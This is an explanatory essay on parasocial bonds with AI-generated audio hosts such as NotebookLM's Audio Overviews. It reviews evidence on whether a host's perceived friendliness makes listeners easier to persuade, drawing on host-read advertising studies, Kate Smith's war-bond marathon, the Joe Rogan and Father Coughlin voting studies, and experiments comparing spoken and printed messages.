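# Parasocial trust in AI-generated audio hosts as a channel for persuasion

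## AI hosts and parasocial bonds: the basic ideas

An AI host is a synthetic voice, or a pair of voices, that presents a podcast, radio programme or audio briefing from a machine-written script. Suppose a listener wants to catch up on plans to close a local hospital and uploads a news story to NotebookLM, Google's research tool. A few minutes later, two friendly synthetic voices, one male and one female, discuss the story. One explains the hospital's budget while the other says "right" or "exactly". They interrupt each other and, near the end, ask what "you" think.

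Human podcasters talk this way too, and listeners often come to feel they know them. That feeling can make a host more persuasive. The worry about AI hosts is that listeners will feel the same way about software and believe it more than its content deserves.

The hosts' friendliness doesn't depend on the content. Soon after Google released these Audio Overviews in September 2024, *Google's AI podcast hosts draw crowds* (Axios, 2024) described chatter full of pauses, "like"s and "um"s. One user had uploaded a document made up of two childish words repeated a thousand times, and the voices spent ten good-humoured minutes discussing what it might mean. *AI-generated podcasts* (Rettberg, 2026) calls this manner "synthetic intimacy": the phrases and noises that human podcasters use to connect with an audience, but without an actual person in an actual place. In the episodes Rettberg analysed,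 the voices used "I" constantly, but a host claimed a personal experience only once, in a story about walking past a friend while staring at a phone.

### A relationship with someone who cannot hear you

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl named the para-social relationship in 1956, in *Mass Communication and Para-Social Interaction*, an article for the journal *Psychiatry*. They defined it as a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer" (quoted in Reagle, *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*). Researchers now distinguish parasocial interaction, the sense while listening of being in an exchange with a media figure who cannot hear you, from a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with that figure that lasts between episodes. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personalised AI agents, calls the distinction foundational. A listener can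 easily have the interaction without the relationship, for example by enjoying a stand-in presenter's company for an hour without forming a lasting bond.

Broadcasters create the sense of an exchange mostly by guessing how the audience will respond. A presenter who can't hear the audience asks a question, leaves a gap, then says "I know, I couldn't believe it either," as though someone had answered. Horton and Wohl held that the better the performer appears to react to this imagined audience, the more readily the real one plays its part. They called the result a "simulacrum of conversational give and take". Hippel (2003) explains in *Parasoziale Interaktion* that direct address matters a great deal because it turns an onlooker into a participant in the conversation. The audience can choose among the relationships on offer and leave at any moment, but it can't change one, because nothing it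 says reaches the performer.

Two AI voices chatting to each other fit this account rather well. Rettberg describes the listener as a potential third participant in the conversation, whom the hosts occasionally address.

The lasting bond comes from repetition. Horton and Wohl wrote that "the persona offers, above all, a continuing relationship", using "persona" for the character a performer presents on air. A columnist for the radio station WGLT (2005) quoted the line to explain a fondness for the bar in the sitcom *Cheers*, while admitting that its regulars "didn't even really exist". So the persona need not be real, or at least need not be anyone the audience could meet. Audio Overviews have some of the same regularity because they use the same two default voices in every episode, whatever the subject.

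Listeners formed bonds with scripted radio characters long before AI hosts existed. Around 1950, the American programme *Lonesome Gal* featured a nameless woman murmuring to the listener as if to her one true love. The show, recordings of which are held in the special collections at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, sold beer and tobacco to a mostly male audience. The performer, Jean King, hid her identity until 1953 and wore a mask for public appearances. Her followers bonded with a character while knowing nothing about the performer, which is much of what an AI host offers. But they knew that a woman was speaking, so we can't tell from the history of radio whether the bond survives when listeners know that nobody is.

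Horton and Wohl thought of parasocial relationships as an ordinary supplement to social life, and forming one does not make a listener gullible or ill. Hippel complains that later researchers kept wrongly defining these relationships by the extreme cases, in which the bond replaces human company.

### Measuring the bond

Researchers usually measure parasocial bonds by questionnaire. Rubin, Perse and Powell published the standard one in 1985. It has twenty statements about television newscasters, and respondents mark how far they agree with each on a five-point scale. Hippel's reproduction of the scale includes "I sometimes make remarks to my favorite newscaster" and "I would like to meet my favorite newscaster in person". Another statement concerns whether the news is easier to watch when newscasters joke around with one another, as the hosts of Audio Overviews do. Later researchers adapted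 the scale to media figures in general. *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships in Early Adolescence* gives "I think this person is like an old friend" as a typical item from that version.

A problem with these items, Hippel points out, is that wanting to meet a newscaster is a wish for ordinary social contact that any fan might have. *Connecting Generations in the Digital Age* reports a related criticism, that the older scale often measures general liking. A newer set of questions, from Hartmann and Goldhoorn in 2011, asks directly about the experience of interaction: whether respondents felt that the character was aware of them, knew they were there, and reacted to what they said or did.

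The choice of questionnaire strongly affects the scores. Möri, Mangold and Fahr (2026), in *Enriching research of parasocial experiences through better measurement of parasocial processing (PSP)*, gave both kinds to two samples of 500 people in the United States, who answered about a character from something they had watched. The averages were 3.23 and 3.24 out of 5 on a ten-item version of the Rubin scale, but 1.42 and 1.53 on the direct questions about interaction, close to the lowest possible score. Respondents felt fairly warmly towards the characters but mostly didn't feel noticed by them. Presenters who greet the audience would probably score higher, and the researchers had asked some respondents to think of a character they disliked or barely engaged with. Even so, when an experiment reports a high "parasocial interaction" score for an AI host, it is worth checking which questions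 produced it, because a high score on the Rubin scale may mean little more than that people found the voice pleasant.

The evidence on sound alone is also limited. *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* (Schramm, Liebers, Biniak and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 281 studies from 2016 to 2020, and only eight dealt with radio, music or podcasts.

### Liking, trusting, believing and being persuaded

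People treat four different things as one when they talk about trust in a host. In the hospital story, for example, the AI host might mention that the hospital loses four million pounds a year.

Liking the host means enjoying its company. Trusting the host means expecting it to be accurate and honest. Researchers call this source credibility and divide it into how expert and how trustworthy the speaker seems. Judging the claim credible means thinking the four million figure is accurate. Changing one's mind means, for instance, opposing the closure before the episode and supporting it afterwards.

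Any of these can happen without the others. Many people like a comedian whose grasp of public finance they wouldn't trust. A listener with no view of the host can accept the four million figure because it matched last week's newspaper, and still oppose the closure because they think hospitals aren't supposed to make money. A listener who finds both voices irritating may still change sides because the argument was good, which isn't a problem. The complaint about AI hosts is about *excess* belief. Researchers can detect it by keeping the script the same, changing only who or what presents it, and seeing whether belief changes.

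Questionnaires can also blur the four. The relationship scale that Möri and colleagues used includes the statement "I could trust CHARACTER completely". If a study uses this scale and finds that people with strong parasocial relationships also trust the figure more, part of that result arises because the scale already measures trust.

A pilot study with adolescents shows how to measure a parasocial bond separately from persuasion. *The Effect of the Promotion of Vegetables by a Social Influencer* tested whether an influencer called Kalvijn could get young people to eat vegetables. The researchers measured the bond with thirteen statements, such as "I like to hear Kalvijn's voice". They used five more, such as "Kalvijn wants to influence his followers", to measure persuasion knowledge, which is a person's awareness that a message is meant to influence them. Then they counted the vegetables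 each participant ate. Only the count bears directly on persuasion, which is a change in attitude or behaviour caused by a message and measured against people who did not receive it. Persuasion knowledge is still worth measuring because it usually makes people resist, and a friendly host may make them less aware of the attempt to influence them.

### Kinds of AI host

NotebookLM made the two-voice discussion of a document famous. Google's help page *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM* lists variants, including a formal debate between the hosts and a single-speaker brief of under two minutes. AI radio presenters fill a slot in a station's schedule. In October 2024, the Polish public station OFF Radio Kraków put three on the air.

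Other stations clone a presenter they already have. Voice cloning means synthesising speech in the voice of a particular real person. In 2023, Live 95.5 in Portland, Oregon, introduced "AI Ashley", a clone of its host Ashley Elzinga. Listeners may extend to a clone the bond they formed with the human host over years, so experiments with unfamiliar synthetic voices could understate a clone's influence. It isn't always clear whether a voice is a clone. Rettberg reports that the NPR host David Greene has sued Google, claiming that the male Audio Overview voice replicates his own. Google denies any connection.

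Personalised briefings contain material selected for one listener. The *Washington Post* launched one, Your Personal Podcast, in December 2025. Mass-produced podcast networks publish AI shows in bulk, alongside human ones, to earn advertising money. A year after Audio Overviews appeared, one such network, Inception Point AI, was making about 3,000 episodes a week. Some hosts also take questions. In NotebookLM's interactive mode, the listener presses a button to join, waits for the hosts to call on them, and asks a question aloud. The hosts answer from the uploaded documents and then resume the programme.

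That last type is a conversation. The rest are normally recordings, or broadcasts that work like recordings, so they count as static messages, which don't respond to their audience. A personalised briefing is still static while it plays, even though the listener's choices shaped it beforehand. The same episode can be a conversation for one person and a static message for another. According to Google, people who receive an Audio Overview through a shared link can't interact with it, so only the person who made the episode can argue with the hosts.

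In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) argues that researchers should stop applying the word "parasocial" to chatbots and voice assistants. Horton and Wohl had in mind something "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer", and an exchange with a machine that answers back is none of those things. Even if the machine only simulates its side, Banks argues, the exchange can be reciprocal, because reciprocity requires each turn to depend on the one before but doesn't require intention or equality. People also read thoughts into their dogs, and nobody calls that relationship parasocial. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* cites a similar but milder caution from a 2025 review by Liu.

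One can doubt that people have real relationships with chatbots and still accept the point about structure. A recorded AI host meets every condition Horton and Wohl set, but an interactive one doesn't. The interactive host also has a means of persuasion that the recording lacks, because it can find out why a listener objects to closing the hospital and answer that objection, while a recording's producers have to guess the objection in advance. So an experiment in which a chatbot changed people's minds over several turns of argument is weak evidence about how a podcast persuades, even if the two sound alike.

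### Reading the numbers, and the chain they have to support

Experiments on persuasion mainly report their results as a difference in percentage points or as a relative change. Suppose 40% of the people who heard nothing support closing the hospital, against 44% of those who heard the episode. The effect is 4 percentage points, or a 10% relative increase. The second figure sounds more impressive, but both describe the same result. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to a little over 8 points, so even a fairly large experiment can leave it unclear whether the episode had an effect.

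When people answer on a rating scale, researchers often report a standardised effect size instead:

d = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If support on a 0–100 scale has a standard deviation of 25 and the episode raises the average by 5, then d = 5/25 = 0.2, which is small by convention. If answers follow a bell curve, the average listener is at about the 58th percentile of those who heard nothing.

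The concern about AI hosts rests on a chain of several such effects. In this argument, cues of company, such as banter and addressing the listener as "you", create a bond, which produces trust. Trust then lowers resistance, which lets the message change an attitude. The effect shrinks along the chain. If the cues raised the bond by half a standard deviation, and each later step passed on half of what reached it, the attitude would move by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That would be too small for most experiments to detect. But the total effect also depends on how many people listen, and a shift of one percentage point among a million listeners is 10,000 people.

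## How listeners come to trust a human host, and what that trust does

Human hosts earn most of their trust while talking about unimportant things. A breakfast radio presenter who discusses a hospital closure has already spent months talking about traffic, football and their kitchen. By then regular listeners have an opinion of the presenter, which may affect how they judge a four million pound figure quoted in the discussion.

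### How the bond forms

For *One of Us* (2024), a study of podcasts hosted by stand-up comedians, Maloney Yorganci and McMurtry interviewed ten people, including a 27-year-old listener they call Georgia. At first she couldn't tell apart the two hosts of the British podcast *What's Upset You Now?*, but she learned to recognise each by his laugh. Eventually she knew what they disliked, what their lives were like and "even what their internet provider is". She picked this up over repeated episodes, much as people get to know a colleague.

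To find out what makes a host seem authentic, the researchers started from a list of markers by the media scholar Gunn Enli. They dropped predictability and ambivalence, which turned out to be redundant, and added similarity and freedom, which came up in the interviews. Of the resulting seven markers, ordinariness, immediacy and similarity helped to make the host feel like a friend, while freedom, spontaneity, imperfection and confessions helped listeners feel that they knew the host.

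Immediacy is the sense of sharing the moment with the host, and hosts can create it through direct address, topical jokes and private words. A fan of the Turkish podcast *O Tarz Mı?*, whom the researchers call Ivy, felt like part of the team once she understood the vocabulary its hosts had made up. When one of the hosts, Bengi Apak, confessed to skin problems that made her uncomfortable on camera, Ivy took it as something they had in common. A single disclosure can therefore make a host seem better known, more ordinary and more like the listener, which is partly why it is hard to say which marker matters most.

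The review *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters* lists similarity, attractiveness, competence and credibility among the factors that help explain strong bonds with people on social media. Listeners judge similarity generously. One man in the interviews called his favourite host a female version of himself, and another described Joe Rogan, who presents one of the most popular podcasts in the world, as a "really common guy".

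Imperfection is the oddest marker, because faults normally count against a broadcaster. One interviewee complained that the comedian Bill Burr rambles, but still chose his podcast as her favourite. Another found Iliza Shlesinger "kind of messy" and therefore "really human". This makes some sense, because someone who wanted to manipulate an audience would probably edit out the flaws, so leaving them in looks like evidence that the host has nothing to hide. That inference depends on flaws being hard to fake, but software can now add them on demand.

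A host's independence comes closest to being a good reason for trust, because a speaker with no employer has less reason to repeat an employer's line. A fan of Tim Dillon pointed out that subscribers pay for the show, so Dillon "doesn't have a boss". Listeners can also take this reasoning too far. One was sure that Rogan makes his podcast to learn and not for money, though it is hard to know the motives of a stranger who owns a large media business.

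Ten interviews can't establish how bonds form in general. Maloney Yorganci and McMurtry recruited through the first author's personal Facebook and Instagram pages, the interviewees were all between 25 and 32, and everyone already had a favourite host. Someone may find Burr's rambling charming because they already like him. Separating cause from effect would mean following listeners from the first episode, which researchers have rarely done. For decades they studied these bonds with one-off surveys, as Forster (2023) explains in *The Oxford Handbook of Parasocial Experiences*. Some newer studies that do follow people over time have produced results that don't fit the theory. It is too early to say whether the theory is wrong or the questionnaires aren't sensitive enough to detect the changes.

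Podcast reviews provide a larger but rougher sample. In *Five Stars Because They Tell It Like It Is*, Funk, Lawrie and Speakman (2023) collected roughly 21,000 Apple Podcasts reviews of 48 shows in six genres: mainstream news, conservative news, far-right news, true crime, sport and business. They first read reviews of a few daily news shows closely. Even when reviewing short bulletins, people wrote about hosts as company. One reviewer said the reporters "have become old friends". Reviewers praised far-right hosts more often and more intensely, calling one brilliant and crediting another with "clear eyes and a sober mind".

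The researchers then used a program to count words associated with personal connection, such as "friend", "I", "thanks" and "honesty". Reviews of mainstream news contained significantly fewer words about people, satisfaction, optimism and shared values than reviews in any of the other five genres. The warmer language was not unique to fans of far-right podcasts, since fans of business podcasts also wrote more warmly than fans of mainstream news. Mainstream journalists often deliberately hold back their personalities, and their listeners may respond with similar reserve.

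Word counts are a weak measure of a bond, however. Reviews of a show named after its presenter will contain more sentences with "he" and "his" regardless of how listeners feel about him. The 2,672 pages of reviews came from only eight shows per genre, and reviews of the same show tend to resemble each other. The analysis treated the pages as separate observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. People who write reviews are also unusual listeners.

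### How a bond could change what people believe

Suppose a stranger on the radio says that the hospital loses four million pounds a year and ought to close. A sceptical listener may think of objections, such as who calculated the figure and whether it includes emergency care. Researchers call this counter-arguing. The listener may also feel reactance, an urge to resist being told what to think because it seems to restrict their freedom to decide. A third defence is persuasion knowledge, or noticing the attempt to persuade.

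Emily Moyer-Gusé argued in *Toward a Theory of Entertainment Persuasion* (2008) that a parasocial bond can weaken two defences against persuasion. She was writing about entertainment with a deliberate message, such as a soap opera written to encourage safer sex. Viewers who feel that a character is a friend are less likely to feel they are being told what to do, so they have less to react against. They are also less inclined to look for flaws in what the character says. The same reasoning extends easily to a podcast host, who spends even more time sounding like a friend.

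The bond's effect on persuasion knowledge is more complicated, because researchers distinguish two kinds. Conceptual persuasion knowledge is recognising that something is an advertisement or a pitch. Evaluative persuasion knowledge is the critical attitude that usually follows, such as finding the pitch dishonest or biased. A listener can have the first without the second, for example by recognising an advert but trusting the host not to recommend rubbish.

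A listener's bond with a host can also persuade for good reasons. If a presenter has been right about local politics for ten years, a listener has good reason to give new claims on the subject some weight without checking each one. Trust becomes excessive when it comes from things that have little to do with accuracy, like a nice laugh, or when listeners trust a host on hospital finance because of a good record on comedy. Most studies of hosts don't separate reasonable trust from excessive trust. They measure whether people who feel closer to a host are easier to persuade, which would be true in both cases.

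*Antecedents and Effects of Parasocial Relationships* (Tukachinsky, Walter and Saucier, 2020) pooled 120 studies from four decades of research. Parasocial relationships correlated strongly with persuasive outcomes and with factors that also foster ordinary friendships, such as similarity. The analysis found no significant link with loneliness or other social deficiencies, which counts against the idea that only isolated people form these bonds.

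Parasocial relationships and parasocial interaction were also only moderately correlated, yet they didn't differ in their effects on persuasion. If that holds for audio, a host might not need months to become persuasive, since one engaging episode could sway listeners somewhat.

Pooling 120 studies makes a correlation more precise but doesn't show what causes what. People may warm to a host because they accept the host's views. Some of the questionnaires also count trust as part of the bond, and pooling doesn't correct for that.

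### Advertisements that the host reads

In a host-read podcast advertisement, the host interrupts the conversation to recommend a product, such as a mattress, in the same voice. Researchers can easily record the same pitch in another voice, which makes podcast advertising convenient for studying cause and effect.

*Consumer response to podcast advertising* (Brinson, Lemon and colleagues, 2023) compared a host-read promotion with a traditional advertisement for the same brand. Listeners with a stronger bond to the host of the show, a highly rated podcast, had less evaluative persuasion knowledge about the promotion, meaning they were less critical of it. This in turn was associated with a greater intention to find out more about the brand.

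*The roles of parasocial relationships, value co-creation, host-read ads, and persuasion knowledge* (Fisher, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 207 students at an American university. Everyone heard a two-minute podcast segment about personal improvement, interrupted by a 30-second advertisement for Rooted Lifestyle Wear, a clothing brand invented for the study, so nobody had an opinion of it beforehand. Some students heard the presenter read the advertisement, and the others heard a different voice read it.

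Students who reported a stronger bond with the presenter liked the advertisement more, were keener to buy and were more likely to say they would look for information about the brand. Liking for the brand was associated instead with value co-creation, roughly the listener's sense of helping to make the show worthwhile. In a follow-up analysis, Fisher found that the bond reduced how much conceptual persuasion knowledge weakened the advertisement's effect. This fits Brinson and colleagues' finding that knowing you are hearing an advertisement matters less when you like the person reading it.

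Fisher's experiment assigned voices at random, but its results about the bond come from comparing students who happened to feel closer to the presenter with students who didn't. Some people are warmer towards everything they hear, including presenters and clothing brands, and would produce the same pattern. The students also listened for only two minutes, so the questionnaire probably captured a first impression rather than a relationship. With about 100 people per version, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between voices but will often miss one of 0.2.

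Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion but has similar problems. *Podcasting as Advertising Channel* (Wang and Chan-Olmsted, 2024) found in a national survey that a closer relationship with the host and the host-read format were each associated with better attitudes towards brands. According to Radio Ink's *Podcast and Radio Data Align On How Host-Read Ads Win*, campaigns tracked by the company Magellan AI in early 2026 had a response rate of 2.45% for host-read advertisements and 1.51% for pre-produced ones. The host-read rate was about 60% higher, a difference of just under one percentage point. But the campaigns were not randomly assigned. Advertisers choose where to buy host-read spots, and they presumably choose shows with loyal listeners and products that suit them, which could explain some of the difference.

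Advertising is also an easy test of a host's persuasiveness, because most people don't hold strong views about clothing brands and have little reason to defend the ones they hold. A host who can sell a sweatshirt may still fail to change listeners' minds about hospital closures.

### Kate Smith sells war bonds

On 21 September 1943, the singer Kate Smith went on the air 65 times over about eighteen hours, usually for a minute or two, to ask listeners of the American network CBS to buy war bonds, which were loans to the government. Listeners pledged about 39 million dollars. The sociologist Robert Merton studied the day with Marjorie Fiske and Alberta Curtis and published the results in 1946 as *Mass Persuasion*. They analysed what Smith had said, polled nearly a thousand people, and interviewed another 100 New York listeners at length, 75 of whom had pledged.

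Listeners repeatedly said they believed Smith was sincere. The offer itself doesn't explain their response, since film stars and politicians were selling the same bonds and anybody could buy them at a bank.

Merton traced this belief to several causes. One was the marathon itself. Much of what Smith said was about sacrifices by soldiers and their families, and she seemed to be making one herself, broadcasting hour after hour as her voice tired. Some listeners worried about her health. Merton called this "propaganda of the deed" because the act persuaded people in a way that her words alone wouldn't have. The appeal also fitted the person listeners thought they knew from years of broadcasts, patriotic songs and charity work. They believed that she had nothing to gain from the day, although she otherwise made a very good living from sponsored programmes.

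Smith's ordinariness mattered too. She was a large, homely woman at a time when other celebrities presented themselves as glamorous, and people described her much as podcast fans describe their favourite comedians eighty years later. The marathon was also a little like a conversation. People could phone in pledges, and Smith kept reporting how the pledges were going, so listeners could feel they had changed what she said next.

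Merton thought people valued sincerity so much because American commercial life was full of pseudo-Gemeinschaft. Gemeinschaft is the German word for a community whose members share values and care about each other. In pseudo-Gemeinschaft, people pretend to take a personal interest in someone in order to manipulate them, as a salesman might by asking after your children. People who meet this every day become suspicious of everybody and long for someone they can believe. Smith seemed to be that person. On this account, widespread distrust makes an apparently sincere voice more powerful.

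Merton wasn't accusing Smith of faking concern, though the term may seem to suit friendly synthetic hosts. Her listeners had some real evidence of her sincerity, since speaking for eighteen hours is exhausting and few people would do it for a cause they didn't care about. A synthetic voice can speak that long without effort, so listeners couldn't judge its sincerity from the same marathon.

The study is limited evidence that trust causes persuasion, because Merton had no comparable group of people who heard the same appeals from somebody else. Many listeners already planned to buy bonds eventually, and an admired singer gave them an occasion. People are also poor judges of why they did something, especially when one explanation is flattering, in this case that a good woman moved them to patriotism. It is therefore unknown how much of the 39 million dollars resulted from trust in the singer,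 but the interviews do show what that trust felt like and what listeners saw as reasons for it.

### Do listeners just choose hosts they agree with?

People who distrust the government tend to pick hosts who distrust it too. If listeners agree with a host before they grow attached, then a devoted and like-minded audience is not evidence of persuasion. The reviews that Funk and colleagues read give this objection some support, because they include listeners who had a bond with a show and left when its politics no longer suited them. Reviewers of the *Fox News Rundown* stopped listening because they thought the show had become too soft on liberals, and an NPR listener quit after six years over its supposed hostility to Donald Trump.

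Allowing for people's earlier opinions helps only a little. Petrova's PsyPost article *Listening to Joe Rogan was a stronger predictor of a Trump vote* (2026) described research in which listening to Rogan predicted voting for Trump in 2024 even after accounting for how people had voted before. But someone already drifting to the right in 2023 might have started listening to Rogan along the way. Researchers need something that makes people listen for reasons unrelated to their politics.

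Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2026), in *The Joe Rogan Effect*, found a candidate in cage fighting. Rogan has long been the lead commentator for the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC), which stages events in different American cities. When the UFC comes to town, some local people get interested in Rogan. The researchers compared voting before and after events, in counties that hosted them and counties that didn't. Since a city might host an event just as its politics were changing anyway, they also used older people and young women as a check. Rogan's audience is heavily male and his political influence should be greatest among the young, so the estimate is roughly:

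effect = (change in the gap between young men and young women) − (change in the same gap among older people)

Here "young" means aged 19 to 28, and the outcome is whether people who voted in a party primary chose the Republican one.

The estimate for all elections combined was close to zero because it averaged two opposite results. In transcripts of the podcast, the researchers found that Rogan spoke warmly of the left-wing Democrat Bernie Sanders during the 2016 and 2020 campaigns and of Trump in 2024. In the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, the Republican share among young men fell by about 1.5 percentage points after a UFC event, relative to the comparison groups. In 2024, it rose by about 2.5 points. Boxing matches and NASCAR races produced no such reversal, and neither did UFC events before primaries in which Rogan had no favourite.

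Trump regularly attends UFC events, so the fights themselves might make young men more Republican. That could explain some of the 2.5 points in 2024, but it wouldn't make them vote in Democratic primaries in 2016 or 2020, which is why the reversal is impressive. The events might also have made young men more interested in politics generally. The Democrats had the real contest in 2020 and the Republicans had it in 2024, so newly interested voters would have gone to different parties in those years whatever Rogan said. Both parties had a contest in 2016, so that year is the better test, but the main estimate combines it with 2020.

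The size of the effect is also hard to explain by the amount of extra listening. Ash and colleagues had tracking data from a panel of internet users for 2022 to 2025. In the 150 days after a local event, the chance that a young man consumed something from a Rogan channel on a given day rose by 0.48 percentage points more than in the comparison groups, which adds up to about 0.7 extra listening days per young man. If one young man in twenty did all the extra listening, each would have listened on about 14 more days, and half of them would have had to switch primaries to move the total by 2.5 points. The panel covers only YouTube and Spotify, so it misses some listening, and primary voters may differ from other young men. Even so, it would be surprising if the podcast alone caused the whole effect.

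The design handles selection fairly well, because young men didn't choose where the UFC held its events. It identifies the effect of more exposure to Rogan, or to everything that came with the fights. Ash and colleagues think a trusted, recurring relationship helps explain the result, and they point out that under a tenth of the podcast's talk has a political slant, compared with a third to two-thirds on the cable news programmes they examined. Listeners may well resist political remarks less when they come in the middle of three hours on comedy and elk hunting. But nobody measured how attached the young men were to Rogan, so this explanation remains a guess.

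An older case has better data on exposure. Father Charles Coughlin was a Catholic priest whose radio programme reached 30 million Americans a week in the 1930s. He at first supported Franklin Roosevelt, then turned fiercely against him before the 1936 election. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, used terrain to measure the broadcasts' effect. Two counties at the same distance from a transmitter can receive very different signals if one lies behind a ridge. Wang calculated the strength of Coughlin's signal in each county, holding constant the strength it would have had over flat, empty ground. The remaining differences in signal came largely from the terrain, and voters hadn't chosen where to live because of Coughlin.

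In the 1,978 counties outside the South, a signal one standard deviation stronger cut Roosevelt's share of the vote, which averaged 57%, by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.59, 95% confidence interval roughly 1.2 to 3.6). The effect was larger where more families owned a radio, as expected if the broadcasts caused it. Wang found a similar effect when comparing each county's 1936 vote with its 1932 vote.

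In a 1938 poll, a signal one standard deviation stronger went with about 12 percentage points more people saying they had listened regularly before the election. Dividing the estimated vote loss by this figure suggests about one lost Roosevelt vote for every five additional regular listeners. This is only a rough guide, since the poll measured signal by state and asked people to remember their habits from two years before. The main estimate of the vote loss also shrank when Wang included the South, to 1.4 points with a standard error of 0.87, which is compatible with no effect.

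Most of this evidence, like the Rogan result, is about exposure. Wang's figures for religion come a little closer to measuring the listener's bond with the host. A stronger signal reduced Roosevelt's vote more in counties with many Catholics, who had the most in common with a Catholic priest. Coughlin wanted people to vote for William Lemke of the new Union Party. A stronger signal raised Lemke's vote in heavily Catholic counties but barely changed it in counties with an average number of Catholics, where the votes Roosevelt lost went mainly to the Republican, Alf Landon. It looks as if many listeners absorbed Coughlin's dislike of Roosevelt, while those who felt closer to Coughlin were more willing to follow his instructions. But Catholics may simply have listened more, or heard the same message from their neighbours and parish priests.

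Ronald Reagan's television career separates the effect of a host from the effect of a message more clearly. Reagan presented a drama series in the 1950s, and a study by Xiong, which Wang lists for comparison, linked exposure to the series with votes for him in the 1980 presidential election. The estimated persuasion rate was 11.8%, meaning that exposure persuaded about one in eight of the viewers who wouldn't otherwise have voted for Reagan. Wang lists a similar rate, 11.6%, for Fox News in its early years. The series contained no arguments about the 1980 election, so the effect presumably came from something viewers felt or remembered about Reagan. That might be a bond, although familiarity with the name would also help a candidate.

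The best recent evidence comes from an experiment with video creators rather than audio hosts. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election and encouraged a randomly chosen group to follow five left-leaning creators from August to December. Some of the creators talked mostly about politics, while others made videos about things like food or fashion and only occasionally brought up a policy issue. To keep people watching, the researchers offered some participants 20 dollars for each fortnightly quiz they answered correctly. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos per creator.

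Selection can't explain the results, because participants were randomly assigned creators to follow. In their later donations, the quiz groups favored liberal over conservative causes by about 10 percentage points more than people who had received nothing. Their policy views also moved left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with a group that followed only non-political creators. Part of that difference arose because the non-political group moved right, probably from spending more time on right-leaning social media. The donation result doesn't depend on that shift, because it holds against both comparison groups.

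Several findings suggest that the bond contributed to some of the persuasion. The mostly apolitical creators changed policy views at least as much as the political ones, despite making far fewer political videos, and participants rated them as more trustworthy. Effects were greatest among people who felt most connected to their creators. Similar policy messages sent to another group by email and text generally had less effect. Each finding has another possible explanation: the two kinds of creator made different arguments, participants weren't randomly assigned to feel connected, and a text message is easier to ignore than a video. A cleaner test would have one creator deliver the same political message to two groups, only one of which had already spent several months watching that creator's nonpolitical videos.

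## What a voice adds to a message

A campaigner who wants to close the hospital could print the case for closure as a leaflet or have an AI host read out the same words. If the recording changed more people's minds than the leaflet, the voice must have made the difference. Researchers have run versions of this comparison since at least the 1970s. Stiff and Mongeau (2016) reviewed the experiments in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings* and found no overall persuasive advantage for live, video, audio, printed or computer-based messages.

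That average combines two effects that can cancel each other out. A voice draws attention to the speaker, which helps speakers people like. It also makes difficult material harder to follow, since a listener can't easily go back over a sentence. Some speakers and messages therefore work better aloud, and an AI host has only some of the qualities that help.

### The same words on paper and on tape

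In 1983, Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly gave people a persuasive message from a likeable or an unlikeable communicator, in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The communicator's likeability affected persuasion more on audiotape and videotape than in writing. According to Stiff and Mongeau's summary of the study, however, video helped the likeable communicator and hurt the unlikeable one, while audio worked much like print. The disagreement matters for AI hosts because they usually have a voice but no face.

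An experiment with advertisements supports grouping audio with video rather than with text. In *Effects of Mode of Presentation on the Influence of Source Characteristics*, female college students first read a description that varied either how likeable or how expert the person behind a mobile phone advertisement seemed. They then heard the advertisement on tape or read it on paper. Likeability affected persuasion more among those who listened, while expertise affected it more among those who read.

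An AI host is likable but has no qualifications, so audio probably suits it best. But these students learned about the source from a written description, whereas people judge an AI host mostly by its voice.

Attention to the speaker can also make a message less persuasive. In experiments from the 1970s that Stiff and Mongeau review, trustworthy speakers were more persuasive live or on video than in writing, while untrustworthy speakers were less persuasive. Someone who distrusts software might therefore resist an AI host more than a transcript of the same episode.

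Difficult material tends to be more persuasive in print. In 1976 Chaiken and Eagly wrote two versions of a message that made the same case, one in simple language and one in more sophisticated language. People understood the easy version equally well in every format, but the difficult version was best understood and most persuasive in writing, presumably because they could reread the parts they had missed. Stiff and Mongeau also cite a 2008 study by Braverman in which factual messages worked better in writing, while personal testimonials worked better in audio, where listeners could hear the emotion.

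Software that turns a budget report into a chat removes some of print's advantage, because it simplifies the language before anyone hears it. But an AI host has no testimony to give, so it can't truthfully describe the night an ambulance took its father to the local hospital. It can explain that the hospital loses four million pounds a year, but that kind of message favours print.

Psychologists often explain these results with a distinction that Chaiken (1980) helped to establish. People can process a message systematically, by working through its arguments, or heuristically, by using a shortcut such as assuming that likeable people are usually right. In Chaiken's experiments, readers with a personal stake in the topic changed their minds more when the message contained more arguments. The communicator's likeability made little difference to them, but it mattered to readers who had less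 at stake.

So a listener who lives next to the hospital should care more about the four million figure than about the voices. Someone who hears the episode while driving through another county may judge it by the voices. Chaiken also mentions research in which distraction made people easier to persuade because it kept them from criticising the arguments. Many people listen to podcasts while driving or cooking, but few read leaflets that way. Too much distraction doesn't help a persuader, though, because a listener who misses the argument entirely can't be persuaded by it.

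In politics, a voice probably adds only a little persuasive power overall. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Wittenberg and others, which found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than the same kind of message in text. Video supplies a face as well as a voice, so it would be surprising if a voice alone did much better.

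### What people hear in a voice

A voice can change what people believe about the speaker. For *Mistaking Minds and Machines* (2016), the psychologists Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley had people read a text or hear it spoken, then asked whether a human or a computer had created it. Those who heard the text were more likely to guess a human. Watching a person perform the script in a subtitled clip didn't have this effect, so the effect depended on hearing the speaker. It disappeared when the voice lacked natural changes of pace and intonation.

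That last result was reassuring in 2016, when most synthetic speech was recognizable by its flat delivery. AI hosts now vary their pace and intonation much as people do, the same cue that led Schroeder and Epley's listeners to infer a human author.

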